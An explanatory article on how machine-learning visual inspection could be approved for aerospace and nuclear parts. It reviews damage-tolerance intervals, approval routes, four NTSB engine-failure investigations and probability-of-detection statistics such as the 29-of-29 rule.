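# Certifying machine-learning visual inspection in aerospace and other safety-critical manufacturing

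## How safety-critical parts are inspected and who approves the method

Non-destructive testing (NDT) is the examination of a part for flaws without damaging it. Manufacturers, airlines and power companies use it on parts whose failure can kill people, such as jet-engine blades and disks, aircraft structures, reactor piping and pressure vessels. Inspectors find some flaws by looking directly at the part and others by interpreting images made with X-rays, ultrasound, heat or fluorescent dye. Over the past decade, engineers have trained image-recognition models to do part of this interpretation. Using such a model on critical parts requires going through a chain of approvals that was designed for human inspectors and written procedures.

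Inspectors distinguish between flaws, indications and defects. A flaw is any physical imperfection that an inspection might detect, such as a crack, a pore or an inclusion (foreign material trapped in the metal). An indication is a signal or image feature that may or may not come from a flaw. For example, dye caught in a harmless scratch also produces an indication. A defect is a flaw that exceeds the acceptance limit for the part, so a part can contain flaws and still be fit to fly.

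### A blade and a weld, from manufacture to release

To make a turbine blade for the hot section of a jet engine, a foundry casts metal around a ceramic core and then removes the core, leaving cooling passages inside the blade. Casting such a complicated shape produces flaws. *Detection Transformer with Multi-Scale Fusion Attention Mechanism* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists slag inclusions, cracks, gas cavities and cold shuts (seams where two streams of molten metal met without joining). Scraps of core can also stay behind and block the cooling air. *Neutron Radiography to Detect Residual Core in Investment Cast Turbine Airfoils* (1976) describes how hard these scraps were to find by eye or with ordinary X-rays, and proposes mixing 3 percent gadolinium oxide into the core so that leftovers stand out in a neutron image.

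No single image shows all of this. The Modal Shop's *Gas Turbine Blade Quality Inspection*, a vendor's page, lists the usual checks for a new blade: a visual check, fluorescent dye for the outer surface, X-rays for the interior, ultrasound for wall thickness and X-ray diffraction for the crystal structure. In the dye test, called penetrant inspection, the inspector cleans the blade, applies a liquid that seeps into any crack open to the surface, removes the excess, adds a developer and examines the blade under ultraviolet light. According to *Gas penetrant inspection*, an older paper with a US Navy author, new blades went through three such inspections, and a small percentage still failed early from casting flaws that the inspections had missed. The paper promotes a rival test using krypton gas, so its explanation of the failures is not neutral.

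The blade is inspected again after it enters service. Sand and metal particles strike it at high speed and leave notches from which microcracks grow, as *A Multi-Modal Fusion Network of Visible–Ultraviolet Features for Detecting Aero-Engine Blade Microcracks* explains. Mechanics can look for such damage without dismantling the engine by threading in a borescope, a small camera on a thin tube. The ceramic coating that shields the blade from heat also wears. Thermography helps find patches where the coating has come loose, because an infrared camera records them warming and cooling differently from the rest of the surface.

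The main flaws in a weld between two steel pipes in a nuclear plant are pores, trapped slag, cracks, and places where the weld metal never fused with the pipe. An inspector checks the surface by eye and with dye or magnetic particles, and the interior with X-rays or ultrasound. An X-ray image records how much metal the beam passed through, so a round pore shows up well, but a thin crack lying across the beam hardly changes the amount of metal and may leave no mark. Ultrasound can detect such a crack because the pulse can bounce off its face. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Development of a Nondestructive Inspection Program/Organization* (2013), accordingly describes the orientation of the flaw and X-ray source as "critical".

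Inspectors who judge these images hold graded qualifications. Under the FAA's *Training, Qualification, and Certification of Nondestructive Inspection Personnel* (2014), a Level I inspector carries out specific tests under guidance. A Level II inspector sets up the equipment, interprets the results by deciding whether an indication is relevant, and evaluates the indication against the acceptance criteria. For X-ray work at Level II, the FAA recommends 1,440 hours of experience. A Level III inspector chooses the method, and only a Level III inspector should approve the procedure. After an inspection, the inspector records the date, part, method, result and their own identity. Anyone who overrides the verdict should be at least as well qualified as the inspector who gave it.

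If the blade passes, the manufacturer's quality department signs a release certificate, usually FAA Form 8130-3 in the United States and EASA Form 1 in Europe. An inspection company typically inspects a weld in an operating reactor, but the plant operator is responsible to the regulator for the adequacy of the inspection.

### Damage tolerance: why the smallest reliable crack matters

Damage tolerance is the design method that assumes a part already contains flaws and sets inspections to find them before they become critical. The FAA (2007) brought it into the design rules for life-limited engine parts, which airlines must retire after a fixed life. Turbine disks are the typical example. Engine makers must show that the casing can contain a broken blade, but a casing strong enough to contain a burst disk would be too heavy to fly, according to TU Graz's engine-safety material. Disk failures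 therefore have to be much rarer than blade failures.

The arithmetic is simplest in U.S. Air Force's *Damage Tolerance Inspection Methodology for Slow Crack Growth Metallic Structure* (2012), written for airframes. Engineers assume a crack in the worst place and calculate how long it takes to reach the critical size, at which the part breaks. They schedule the first inspection at half that time. If the inspector finds nothing, they do not treat the part as free of cracks. They assume a crack just below the size that the method can reliably find, and start the clock again from there:

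repeat interval = ½ × (time to reach critical size − time to reach reliably detectable size)

In a hypothetical example, a crack starts at 1 mm, doubles in length every 4,000 flight hours and breaks the part at 32 mm, after 20,000 hours. The first inspection falls at half that time, 10,000 hours. If the method reliably finds cracks of 4 mm, a size this crack reaches after 8,000 hours, then 12,000 hours remain before the part breaks, and the repeat interval is half of that, 6,000 hours.

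If the method is worse than its owners believed and reliably finds only cracks of 16 mm or longer, an inspection can miss a slightly shorter crack when the part has 4,000 hours left before it breaks. The part then breaks 2,000 hours before the next inspection.

A claim about inspection capability is a safety claim because the time allowed between inspections depends on the largest crack the method might plausibly miss. Engineers estimate the reliably detectable crack size from trials that measure the probability of detection, the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size. Finding many cracks smaller than that size is useful but does not justify a longer interval.

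### Four things that "certify" can mean

When a supplier calls an inspection system certified, the word may refer to the product, the organisation, the procedure or the person. Different bodies approve these, based on different evidence.

| What is approved | Aviation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The aviation authority approves the design | The regulator licenses the plant |
| Organisation | The authority approves and audits the manufacturer; customers and accreditation schemes add their own audits | The regulator oversees the operator, who supervises the inspection company |
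| Inspection procedure | A Level III inspector, with the customer's or original maker's engineers where the contract requires it | A qualification body |
| Person | The employer | A general certification scheme, plus the qualification body where the job demands more |

Approval of an organisation concerns its quality system, the documented controls that make each part match the approved design. FAA's *Certificate Management of Production Approval Holders* (2026) sets the number of audits by risk. A manufacturer in the highest class gets at least 18 audits a year at sites where it or its suppliers make parts, plus a full quality-system audit at least every two years, while one in the lowest class may get a single audit in three years. A significant change to the quality system calls for a new risk assessment, and replacing human readers of X-ray images with a model would plausibly count as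 such a change. Large aerospace customers also require many suppliers to hold accreditation from Nadcap, an industry scheme that audits special processes such as welding and NDT. None of these audits measures how small a crack a particular inspection can find.

Approval of the procedure comes closest to that question, and the two industries handle it differently. In aviation it depends largely on the judgement of the Level III inspector and of engineers from the prime contractor, the original manufacturer or the end user. CEN's *Qualification and approval of personnel for nondestructive testing* (2026), the European aerospace standard for inspectors, authorises those engineers to make NDT decisions.

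European nuclear operators use a more formal route, set out in the *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ). An independent panel, called the qualification body, examines a technical justification, which is a written case from physics, modelling and experiment that the inspection will work. The body may also require trials on test pieces with known flaws. ENIQ recommends testing the procedure and equipment in open trials, where the team has to explain its results in detail, and testing people separately, in blind trials if necessary, so that the body can tell where a weakness lies.

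The panel may be part of an outside firm, an independent department of the utility, or a group convened for one job. Its certificate for a procedure does not expire, but it covers only the procedure as examined, and the operator must submit every technical change for assessment. Where regulations require qualification, the regulator gives the approval and treats the certificate as supporting evidence. Routine inspections usually do not need qualification. For pressure equipment, CEN (2004) waives it where a European NDT standard already applies. ENIQ suggests considering qualification where a technique is novel, and a learned model fits that description well.

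Inspectors' certificates do not all carry the same weight. The United States has no national certifying agency, so in aviation the employer usually issues the certificate, and it does not transfer to the next employer. CEN likewise defines certification as the employer's written statement. But under ISO 9712, the general industrial standard, a separate body certifies inspectors. Visual inspection, the method relevant to image models, is the most common, yet the FAA noted in 2013 that industry standards set no certification requirements for visual inspectors. It is still not among the seven methods for which CEN gives detailed requirements.

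### Where an image model fits in

An image model is used at the step where a Level II inspector reads the image. In *Integrating AI in NDE*, Pérez, Ardic and colleagues (2024) consider Level I work, which is taking measurements under supervision, easier to automate because interpretation and decision-making demand far more. CEN's standard already covers the certification of people who operate automatic interpretation systems, but someone else has to assess the systems themselves.

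Most such models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs the network on an image, compares the output with a label that a person has attached to the image, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps many times with different images. Developers keep some images out of training. They use validation images to decide when to stop training and which version to keep, and test images, which should play no part in those choices, to estimate performance on new parts.

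*SFCF-Net* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows the process on cast turbine blades. The team scanned X-ray films into 1,200 images, and experts from blade manufacturers guided the labelling of two kinds of flaw. The team used 840 images for training, 240 for validation and 120 for testing, then cut nine overlapping crops from each. They kept all nine crops in the same group because near-copies of training images in the test set would have inflated the result. Training stopped after 50 consecutive passes through the data without improvement on the validation images.

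On the test images, the regions the model marked overlapped the experts' regions by 88.39 percent on average, background included. That is a good score for outlining flaws, but it is based on pixels, so it does not give the probability of finding a flaw of a given size. Every image in the set contained a flaw, so the score also does not measure how many sound blades the model would reject.

The accuracy of the labels limits how well a machine-learning inspection method can be trained and tested. People can check a label on a surface photograph against the metal itself. *Efficiency-Aware Computational Intelligence for Resource-Constrained Manufacturing Toward Edge-Ready Deployment* (2025) describes a robot that held each engine blade in 12 positions for the camera. The researchers then compared every image with the same area of the real blade to make sure that a marked flaw was not dust. Confirming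 a pore deep inside a casting may require cutting the part open.

A trained model usually gives each image or region a score, say from 0 to 1, and the system reports a flaw when the score is above the decision threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more faint cracks but also produces more false calls, which are reports of flaws in sound areas. A factory could change how many cracks it misses by editing this one number, without changing the model's parameters, so any approval has to name the threshold as well as the model.

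The certificate also has to name the model version. A frozen model's parameters no longer change, and its owners handle it as a fixed piece of software. Some researchers are moving away from frozen models. *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang, 2026) presents a blade inspector that keeps adapting to new images while in use. Adaptation could help when lighting or surface finish changes, but it fits badly with a certificate that must be reviewed at each technical change, because the model in use would no longer be the one that passed the trial.

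Developers can train a detector on labelled flaws or only on images of sound parts. A supervised detector, trained on labelled flaws, reports those kinds of flaw, often with a name and an outline. An anomaly detector, trained only on sound parts, reports whatever departs from them. Anomaly detectors are attractive because flaws are rare in well-run production; Zhang and colleagues list the shortage of casting-flaw images, and their uneven spread across types, among the main obstacles to training. An anomaly detector may also catch a kind of flaw that nobody thought to label. However, a harmless change such as a new polishing method can trigger it, and an inspector cannot compare "unusual" with an acceptance limit. Wang and colleagues reject anomaly detectors for cast blades because risk assessment and repair depend on the type of flaw. *Interpretable Computer Vision for Defect Detection in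 X-ray Tomography* (2026) likewise starts from the observation that inspectors want to know the nature of a defect as well as its presence.

With either kind, the person who must approve the procedure is dealing with something unfamiliar. ENIQ asks for every decision step to be written down clearly and traceably. It regards a procedure without full decision steps as unsuitable for qualification, because the results could depend too much on one expert's experience. A frozen model's parameters are fixed, but nobody can read them as decision steps. A Level III inspector or a qualification body must therefore find other evidence that justifies relying on the model.

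## Accident investigations: flaws that inspections missed

The case for approving an image model depends partly on how well human inspectors do the same work, and accident investigations provide some evidence of this. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, without assigning legal fault. After an engine part breaks, metallurgists can often tell from the fracture surface how large the crack was at the last inspection. Investigators can then ask why the inspector accepted the part. In all four cases below, a person made the final decision.

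### United 232: a flaw from the melting of the metal

On 19 July 1989 the fan disk in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst at cruising altitude. A fan disk is the heavy titanium wheel that holds the large blades at the front of the engine. The failure disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The crew steered with the throttles of the two remaining engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa. According to the NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), 111 of the 296 people aboard died, and another passenger died of injuries 31 days later.

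The flaw formed when one spot in the molten titanium absorbed too much nitrogen and solidified into a hard, brittle patch called a hard alpha inclusion. It ended up at the surface of the disk's bore, the central hole, where the stress is high.

The metal went through four inspections before the disk entered service, and none found the inclusion. The titanium supplier tested the billet with ultrasound. The engine maker, General Electric, tested the roughly machined disk with ultrasound, then etched it with acid, which makes abnormal metal visible at the surface. It inspected the finished disk with fluorescent dye.

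Ultrasound detects a hard alpha inclusion only if there are cracks or voids around it, because the boundary between the inclusion and the normal titanium is too gradual to return a strong echo. The NTSB thought the inclusion in the accident disk may have had none in 1971, although it could not rule out a badly performed inspection. A sister disk that also passed ultrasonic inspection in 1971 supports the first explanation. General Electric recalled it after the accident and found a similar inclusion with ultrasound, because there were tiny cracks around it.

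The acid etch missed the flaw because General Electric etched the rough shape, when about 4 mm of metal still had to come off the bore. The inspector therefore examined a surface that was later machined away. The NTSB concluded that an etch of the finished disk would have revealed the flaw.

Ultrasonic inspection at the same factory also produced a false call. The factory's records list a second disk with the same serial number as the one that passed inspection and later burst. General Electric rejected this second disk in June 1971 because of an ultrasonic indication. An outside laboratory confirmed the signal, but General Electric found no defect when it cut the disk open.

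The inclusion cracked when the engine first ran at full thrust, and the crack grew with each flight. Over 17 years the disk passed six dye inspections, the last at United's overhaul shop in 1988, 760 flights before the accident. The NTSB had two estimates of the crack's length at that last inspection. A discoloured zone on the fracture surface, which it attributed to the inspection process, was 12.1 mm long, and General Electric's crack-growth calculation gave 12.6 mm. United calculated a smaller crack, but the investigators considered its assumptions unrealistic.

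Chemists also found traces of the dye fluid on the fracture surface, so the fluid had entered the crack. United argued that shot peening, which compresses a metal surface by blasting it with small beads, might have held the crack closed. It then looked for cases in which dye could not reveal a large crack in a peened titanium part, but found only cases with small cracks. The NTSB concluded that the crack was detectable.

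Nobody knows what the inspector saw. The disk hung from a cable through its bore, and the cable covered part of the surface. To reach that part, a worker had to lift the disk sharply and turn it. The inspector may not have turned it far enough, or loose developer powder may have fallen from the cable and hidden the crack. Inspectors were also used to finding indications near the blade slots at the rim and rarely found any in the bore, so this inspector may have looked at the bore only briefly.

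The NTSB gave the probable cause as "inadequate consideration given to human factors limitations" in United's inspection and quality control. Board member Jim Burnett dissented. He listed the defective disk as the first cause, followed by the missed crack and an aircraft design that left the hydraulics exposed to engine fragments.

The board recommended research to simplify or automate inspections and a "second set of eyes" for critical parts. It also asked the FAA to require damage tolerance for engine parts whose failure could threaten the aircraft. General Electric had calculated a life of 54,000 flights for a defect-free disk, and the FAA had approved a third of that, 18,000. The disk burst after 15,503 flights because it had a flaw from the start.

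The inspections ordered after the accident left little margin for catching a crack before the disk broke. With a hand-held ultrasonic probe, General Electric could just detect a 5 mm corner crack in the most highly stressed part of the bore. It estimated that such a crack would break the disk in about 650 flights, and the interim programme allowed up to 500 flights between inspections. General Electric later added an eddy-current inspection, which uses electric currents to find surface cracks, and the NTSB expected it to detect much smaller cracks.

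### Delta 1288: damage from drilling

On 6 July 1996, the fan hub in the left engine of a Delta Air Lines MD-88 broke apart at about 40 knots during the takeoff run at Pensacola, Florida. The hub holds the fan blades, as the disk did on the DC-10. Fragments entered the rear cabin, killing two passengers and seriously injuring two others.

The NTSB's *Uncontained Engine Failure, Delta Air Lines Flight 1288* (1998) traces the break in an engine hub to a fatigue crack that started in metal damaged during manufacture. Volvo made the hub for the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, and drilled holes in its rim for the 24 tierods that attached it to the next disk. The drilling altered the metal in the wall of one hole. According to a later NTSB recommendation letter, Volvo's tests to reproduce the damage showed that the first, rough drilling could cause it but the later boring and honing could not. The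 test hole that looked most like the failed one had heavily deformed metal of matching hardness.

The NTSB wrote that the damage "went undetected at the time of manufacture". After United 232, the board had recommended etching critical titanium parts in their finished shape. Some engine makers already did this with blue etch anodizing, which shows abnormal metal as lighter or darker areas, and the United investigators had found it about as sensitive as General Electric's acid. The 1998 report nevertheless lists the limitations of blue etch anodizing among its safety issues. Inspectors still have to know which of the patterns that etching reveals are grounds for rejection.

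Delta's maintenance shop later inspected for cracks with fluorescent dye but missed the resulting crack. The NTSB judged the crack detectable and included the failure of Delta's dye inspection process to detect it in the accident's probable cause. Investigators could not determine whether poor cleaning and processing had kept the dye from showing the crack, the inspector had overlooked a visible indication, or both had happened.

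The NTSB found that the shop had no formal method for making sure that an inspector had searched the whole part and followed up each indication. Inspectors also hardly expected to find a crack, which lowers vigilance. The NTSB examined their training and proficiency too, and named insufficient redundancy in the inspection programme as a contributing factor. Its recommendations to the FAA dealt with the limits of the etch, manufacturing defects, standards for dye inspection and the performance of non-destructive testing.

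### United 1175: a crack recorded as paint

The third case leaves much less doubt about what was visible to the inspectors, because investigators could re-examine the inspection's digital images. On 13 February 2018, a fan blade broke off in the right engine of a United Boeing 777 approaching Honolulu. Most of the engine's inlet and covers fell into the sea, but the aircraft landed safely and nobody was hurt.

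The blade was hollow, and the crack had started on an inside wall, where inspectors could not see it or reach it with dye. Pratt & Whitney inspected such blades with thermal acoustic imaging. A worker coats the blade with heat-conducting paint, and a device vibrates it with sound. The vibration makes the two faces of a crack rub together and warm up, and a thermal camera records the warm spot on the outer surface. A computer processes the images, and an inspector evaluates them.

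The NTSB's *Aviation Incident Final Report* (2021) describes two such inspections of the broken blade. The 2010 images showed a small indication where the crack later broke the blade, and the 2015 images showed a larger one in the same place. Both times the inspector attributed the indication to a paint defect and accepted the blade, and the 2015 record is annotated "paint".

Pratt & Whitney introduced thermal acoustic imaging in about 2005 and classified it as a new and emerging technology. Industry practice allowed companies to use such methods without a formal training programme, certified inspectors or a Level III inspector on staff. The company still used that classification in 2018, after inspecting more than 9,000 blades. The inspector who passed the blade in 2015 had received about 40 hours of on-the-job training from a colleague. By comparison, certification in ultrasonic inspection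 required 40 hours of classroom training and 1,600 hours of practice. Pratt & Whitney offered a course on thermal acoustic imaging, but the two inspectors could not attend because they had a backlog of blades to clear.

The inspectors also never learned whether their judgements were right. When they rejected a blade, it went to an engineer, and they didn't hear whether it had been cracked. Conditions in the room caused false indications. Afternoon sun through the windows left ghost images on the scans, and in summer, workers who came in from the hot shop floor to cool off appeared in them.

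The NTSB named the continued "new and emerging" classification as the probable cause, because it had allowed Pratt & Whitney to go without a training and certification programme. It cited the lack of feedback as a contributing factor. The report makes no formal recommendations but lists changes the company made: a curriculum for initial and recurrent training, tinted windows, screens, warning lights and a better air conditioner.

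The company also reviewed the records of all 9,606 blades it had inspected. It removed about 300 of the blades, according to Aviation Week's *Fan Blade Fatigue Evidence In United 777 Engine Failure*.

### United 328: an indication that software had flagged

One blade that stayed in service after that review broke on another United 777 on 20 February 2021, minutes after the plane left Denver. The engine caught fire and parts of its covers fell on a residential area, though again nobody was hurt. The NTSB published its *Aviation Investigation Final Report* in September 2023.

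When the blade was inspected in 2016, the software identified two weak indications very close to where the crack that later broke the blade started. The inspector classed them as extraneous, probably camera noise or loose grit inside the blade. The procedure then in force required either stripping and repainting the blade for a second test or having a team review the images. The NTSB found no record of either. The 2018 reviewers looked at the same images, knowing that a similar blade had just failed, and agreed with the original inspector.

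Engineers estimated from the fracture surface that the crack took 3,150 flights to grow from 1.6 mm to 5.1 mm deep. The blade had flown only 2,979 times since the 2016 inspection, so by this estimate the crack was already more than 1.6 mm deep at that time. The next inspection was not due until 6,500 flights after that one. Two manufacturing faults had shortened the blade's life. Carbon had contaminated its inner surfaces, probably from an unclean argon supply, and a machining error had left a tight radius that raised the local stress.

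After the accident, Pratt & Whitney introduced a new ultrasonic inspection, now required every 275 flights, and the FAA cut the interval for thermal imaging to 1,000 flights. The ultrasonic test can find cracks too small for thermal imaging to detect. By the end of January 2023, it had produced indications in 102 blades. Engineers had cut open the 15 most likely to be cracked and found cracks in nine.

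### Which of these misses a model could have prevented

Investigators open a case after a part breaks, so they rarely see the cracked parts that inspectors correctly rejected. Four accidents therefore cannot show how often inspectors miss cracks. Hindsight also makes the misses look easier to avoid than they were. An investigator who knows where the crack began can go straight to that spot, but the inspector had to examine the whole blade and had no reason to suspect that spot.

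Nobody ran a learned model on the same parts or images in any of the four investigations, so these cases are not evidence that a model would have done better. The assessment below is a judgement based on the information available at each inspection.

| Missed inspection | What there was to detect | Plausible result with a model |
|---|---|---|
| United 232, factory ultrasound | Probably no strong echo | Same miss |
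| United 232, factory etch | Possibly no abnormal metal at the surface | Same miss |
| United 232, last dye inspection | A 12 mm crack with dye in it, perhaps hidden by the cable or powder | Found, if the camera had a clear view |
| Delta 1288, factory inspection | Metal altered by drilling | Depends on the training images |
| Delta 1288, dye inspection | A crack that the NTSB judged detectable | Found, if processing had let the dye show |
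| United 1175, thermal images | An indication that had grown since 2010 | Found, if the labels were right |
| United 328, thermal images | Two weak indications, already flagged by software | No change unless someone followed them up |

A model would have had the best chance of helping with the two dye inspections and the United 1175 images. Unlike a human inspector, it does not get tired or come to expect clean bores after years of seeing them. However, the dye inspections also depended on steps that come before anyone reads an image. If the powder or the cable hid the crack on the United disk, a photograph would not have shown it either. A fixture that turned the disk and photographed every part of the bore would have dealt with the coverage problem, even if a person had read the photographs.

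For the thermal images, even simpler software might have been enough. Without any training on flaws, it could have compared the 2010 and 2015 images and shown that the indication was in the same place and had grown. Paint applied fresh for each test is unlikely to leave a growing mark at one spot.

A model trained on Pratt & Whitney's past inspections, with the inspectors' verdicts as labels, might have repeated their mistake. The spot over the crack would have gone into the training set as paint, and the model would have learned to accept similar spots. Avoiding this requires labels from a stronger test, such as cutting the blade open, and few blades had been through one. The NTSB counted 17 confirmed cracked blades by January 2023, not including the three that had broken off completely, which leaves very few examples for training.

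A supervised detector trained on other kinds of abnormal metal might also have missed the drilling damage on the Delta hub. An anomaly detector might have flagged it, along with harmless differences between drilled holes. The inclusion in the United disk is a harder case for both, because the ultrasound probably never recorded a signal for a model to detect.

Using a model can also create new ways to miss a crack. The United 328 inspector dismissed indications that the software had marked, and a model that produced many more false calls could make such dismissals routine. If a model marks nothing, an inspector may instead stop looking, a tendency known as automation bias.

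Machine learning could also weaken redundancy. After United 232, the NTSB wanted a second inspector to check for flaws, but the second review of the United 328 images repeated the error of the first. A frozen model would normally give the same image the same score twice, so running it again adds no protection. If every repair shop used the same model, they would all miss the same kinds of flaws, whereas human inspectors differ in what they miss.

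A learned system could also enter service the way Pratt & Whitney's thermal acoustic imaging did, as a new technology exempt from the usual requirements. The method kept that status for 13 years and was used on thousands of blades, and nobody outside the company was required to check how often its inspectors were wrong.

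## Trials on parts with known flaws

A trial on parts with known flaws can show how often an inspection misses cracks, which accident investigations cannot. The organisers make or collect flawed parts, mix them with sound ones and have the inspection team examine them blind, without knowing how many flaws there are or where. The organisers then compare the team's calls with the true flaws and fit a curve of probability of detection (POD) against flaw size. The reliably detectable crack size in a damage-tolerance calculation comes from this curve.

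The usual guide in aerospace is the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), or MIL-HDBK-1823A. It is guidance only, and contractors need not comply even if a contract cites it as a requirement. The Department of Defense (2018) revalidated the 2009 text, which remains current. ASTM International, a standards body, publishes E2862 for analyzing hit/miss data. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) cites the 2023 edition.

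NASA's *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture-Critical Metallic Components* (NASA-STD-5009, 2023), now at Revision C, covers metal spacecraft parts that need fracture control. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes the requirement for crewed flight under Revision B as 90 percent detection with 95 percent confidence. Inspectors who use an established method as prescribed can rely on flaw sizes that NASA has already published. Any other method, probably including a machine-learning image reader, needs its own trial.

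### Making the parts and running the test

According to the Department of Defense, a trial aims to find the largest crack the system can miss. The test parts should resemble the real ones in shape, material and surface finish. If the real parts have fine grooves from a lathe but the test parts are ground smooth, the system may make more false calls on the real parts than it did in the trial. The test cracks should also grow as they do in service, because otherwise the trial may be too easy or too hard.

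The handbook recommends at least 60 flawed sites if the inspection reports only a hit or a miss, and at least 40 if it also records the strength of the signal. A site is a place where a flaw could be, such as a bolt hole, so one part can provide several. Sound sites should outnumber flawed ones by at least three to one, to measure false calls and discourage guessing. Flaws close to the size that the system finds 90 percent of the time give the most useful information, while those that are always found or always missed add little. Organisers tend to include too many large flaws because small ones are hard to make.

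The inspectors should be chosen at random from everyone eligible to do the job, since a trial of the best inspector does not show how well the others perform. They work at the production site with the production procedure and decision levels. Where they judge images, the brightness, contrast and room lighting count as test variables. After the trial, the owner may not change the process settings without another demonstration showing the effect of the change.

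Organisers also have to decide which steps of the inspection a trial covers. In dye inspection they may test only the reading of the dye marks, with the dye always applied the same way, but a trial of the complete system has to include variations in how the dye is applied. Tests of image models usually run on stored images and so cover only the reading step. If the dye shows 95 percent of cracks of some size and the model finds 95 percent of those, the whole inspection finds about 90 percent. In the Delta 1288 case, investigators could not tell which of the two steps had failed.

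### The hit/miss curve

For each flaw, the organisers record the size, a, and whether the system found it. They usually fit a logistic regression:

ln(POD / (1 − POD)) = b0 + b1 × ln(a)

The left-hand side, the logit, is the logarithm of the odds of detection. Changing b0 shifts the curve along the size axis, and b1 controls how steeply it rises. Analysts estimate both by maximum likelihood. Any pair of values gives a probability for each result in the trial, POD(a) for a hit and 1 − POD(a) for a miss, and analysts choose the pair that maximizes the product of these probabilities.

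A POD of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1, so the flaw size with a 90 percent chance of detection, called a90, is

a90 = exp((ln 9 − b0) / b1)

Suppose a trial gives b0 = 0 and b1 = 4, with a in millimetres. Since ln 9 is about 2.197, a90 is exp(2.197/4), or about 1.73 mm. The odds of detection equal the fourth power of the size, so the system finds about 6 percent of 0.5 mm cracks, half of 1 mm cracks, 94 percent of 2 mm cracks and 99 percent of 3 mm cracks.

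Analysts sometimes use a instead of ln(a) if it fits better. Others replace the logit with a probit, which is based on the normal distribution and gives a curve of almost the same shape. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) uses a probit for one inspector's first reading of a set of weld images.

### From a90 to a90/95

The a90 of 1.73 mm is an estimate from a limited number of cracks. Another set of cracks from the same source would give a somewhat different value, and about half of such estimates would be too small. Engineers therefore use an upper 95 percent confidence bound on a90, written a90/95. If many teams ran the trial, about 95 percent of their bounds would lie above the true a90.

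*Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges Using Probability of Detection* (Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to calculate it. The method starts with the best-fitting pair of b0 and b1 and keeps every other pair whose log-likelihood is within about 3 of the best. Each pair gives a POD curve, and the lowest curve at each size forms the lower bound. The a90/95 is the size at which this bound reaches 90 percent. Other methods compute the bound separately at each size and usually give a narrower band, so a comparison of two a90/95 values should use the same method for both.

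The number of flaws has a large effect on the bound. If the trial in the example used 60 cracks, with sizes spread evenly from 0.5 to 2.5 mm, the a90/95 would be roughly 2.5 mm by the common large-sample approximation. With 120 cracks it would fall to about 2.1 mm, and with 240 to about 2.0 mm, although the system's ability to detect cracks would be the same. Using 240 cracks instead of 60 would lengthen the repeat interval by about 600 hours for the hypothetical crack in the earlier damage-tolerance example.

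### Using the strength of the signal

Some instruments give a number for each flaw, such as the voltage from an eddy-current probe. The number contains more information than a hit or a miss, which is why 40 flaws may be enough. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring*, explain the standard analysis. The signal follows a straight line in crack length, often after taking logarithms, plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The system reports a crack when the signal exceeds a threshold:

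POD(a) = 1 − Φ((threshold − (b0 + b1 × a)) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and b0 and b1 are the intercept and slope of the signal line, so their values differ from those in the hit/miss model. In an example with 40 cracks in bolt holes, the a90 was 0.033 and the a90/95 was 0.042 in the units of the crack length, a 27 percent margin to allow for the limited data. With 160 cracks the margin would shrink by about half. More data would not reduce σ, because part of it comes from real differences between cracks of the same length. Lindgren (2023), of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, writes in *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics* that eddy-current signals from flaws of equal size can differ by more than 20 percent of the full screen height.

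Kompanets and colleagues considered treating their crack detector's score as a signal of this kind, but rejected the idea because the errors would not follow a normal distribution. They used hits and misses instead. The score is the model's estimate of how likely a crack is, which need not rise in a straight line with crack length and cannot go above 1 however long the crack is.

### The 29-of-29 rule

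A full curve takes many flaws of different sizes. If the engineers only need to show that the system can find flaws of one size, they can use a simpler test with 29 flaws of that size. The system passes if it detects all of them.

The trial uses 29 flaws because that is the smallest number that keeps an inadequate system's chance of finding them all below 5 percent. A system that finds each flaw with a probability of exactly 90 percent finds all 29 with a probability of 0.9 to the power of 29, or about 0.047, and a worse system has a smaller chance. With 28 flaws, the chance would be 0.052, just above the limit. Engineers call this standard 90 percent detection with 95 percent confidence.

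If the system misses one flaw, the trial needs 46 flaws to show 90 percent detection with 95 percent confidence. A system that detects 90 percent of flaws has a probability of about 0.008 of missing none of the 46 and 0.040 of missing exactly one, for a total below 0.05. With two misses, the trial needs 61 flaws. Showing 99 percent detection takes 299 flaws without a miss, since 0.99 to the power of 299 is just below 0.05, and few manufacturers could make that many realistic cracks of one size.

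The test protects the public better than it protects the supplier. A good system often fails:

| True chance of detecting the flaw | Chance of 29 detections in 29 trials |
|---|---|
| 85% | 1% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 95% | 23% |
| 98% | 56% |
| 99% | 75% |

Koshti and colleagues list two approaches that NASA accepted under Revision B for inspection methods outside its standard list, the full curve and this test, which they call the point estimate method. Because even 29 realistic flaws can be hard to produce, they propose a third approach that needs fewer. It works only for signals that depend on flaw size, and NASA's technical authority had to approve each use.

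Passing a trial at one flaw size qualifies an inspection method for larger flaws only if larger flaws are easier to find. That is a reasonable assumption for most instruments but less certain for a machine-learning model. Kompanets and colleagues suggest that their bridge-crack detector may mistake a very long crack for part of the background, because a photograph that shows the whole crack also shows a large area of the bridge. A trial of a model should therefore include some flaws well above the target size.

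### What changes when a model reads the images

POD statistics assume that trials are independent. Because cracked specimens cost more than photographs, developers are tempted to photograph each crack many times. Suppose they take six photographs of each of five cracks and the model detects the crack in all 30. The result appears to pass the 29-of-29 rule, but if the model detects each crack in either all of its photographs or none of them, the trial contains only five independent results. A model with a 90 percent detection rate would pass such a trial 59 percent of the time, and detecting all five cracks shows with 95 percent confidence only that the detection rate exceeds about 55 percent.

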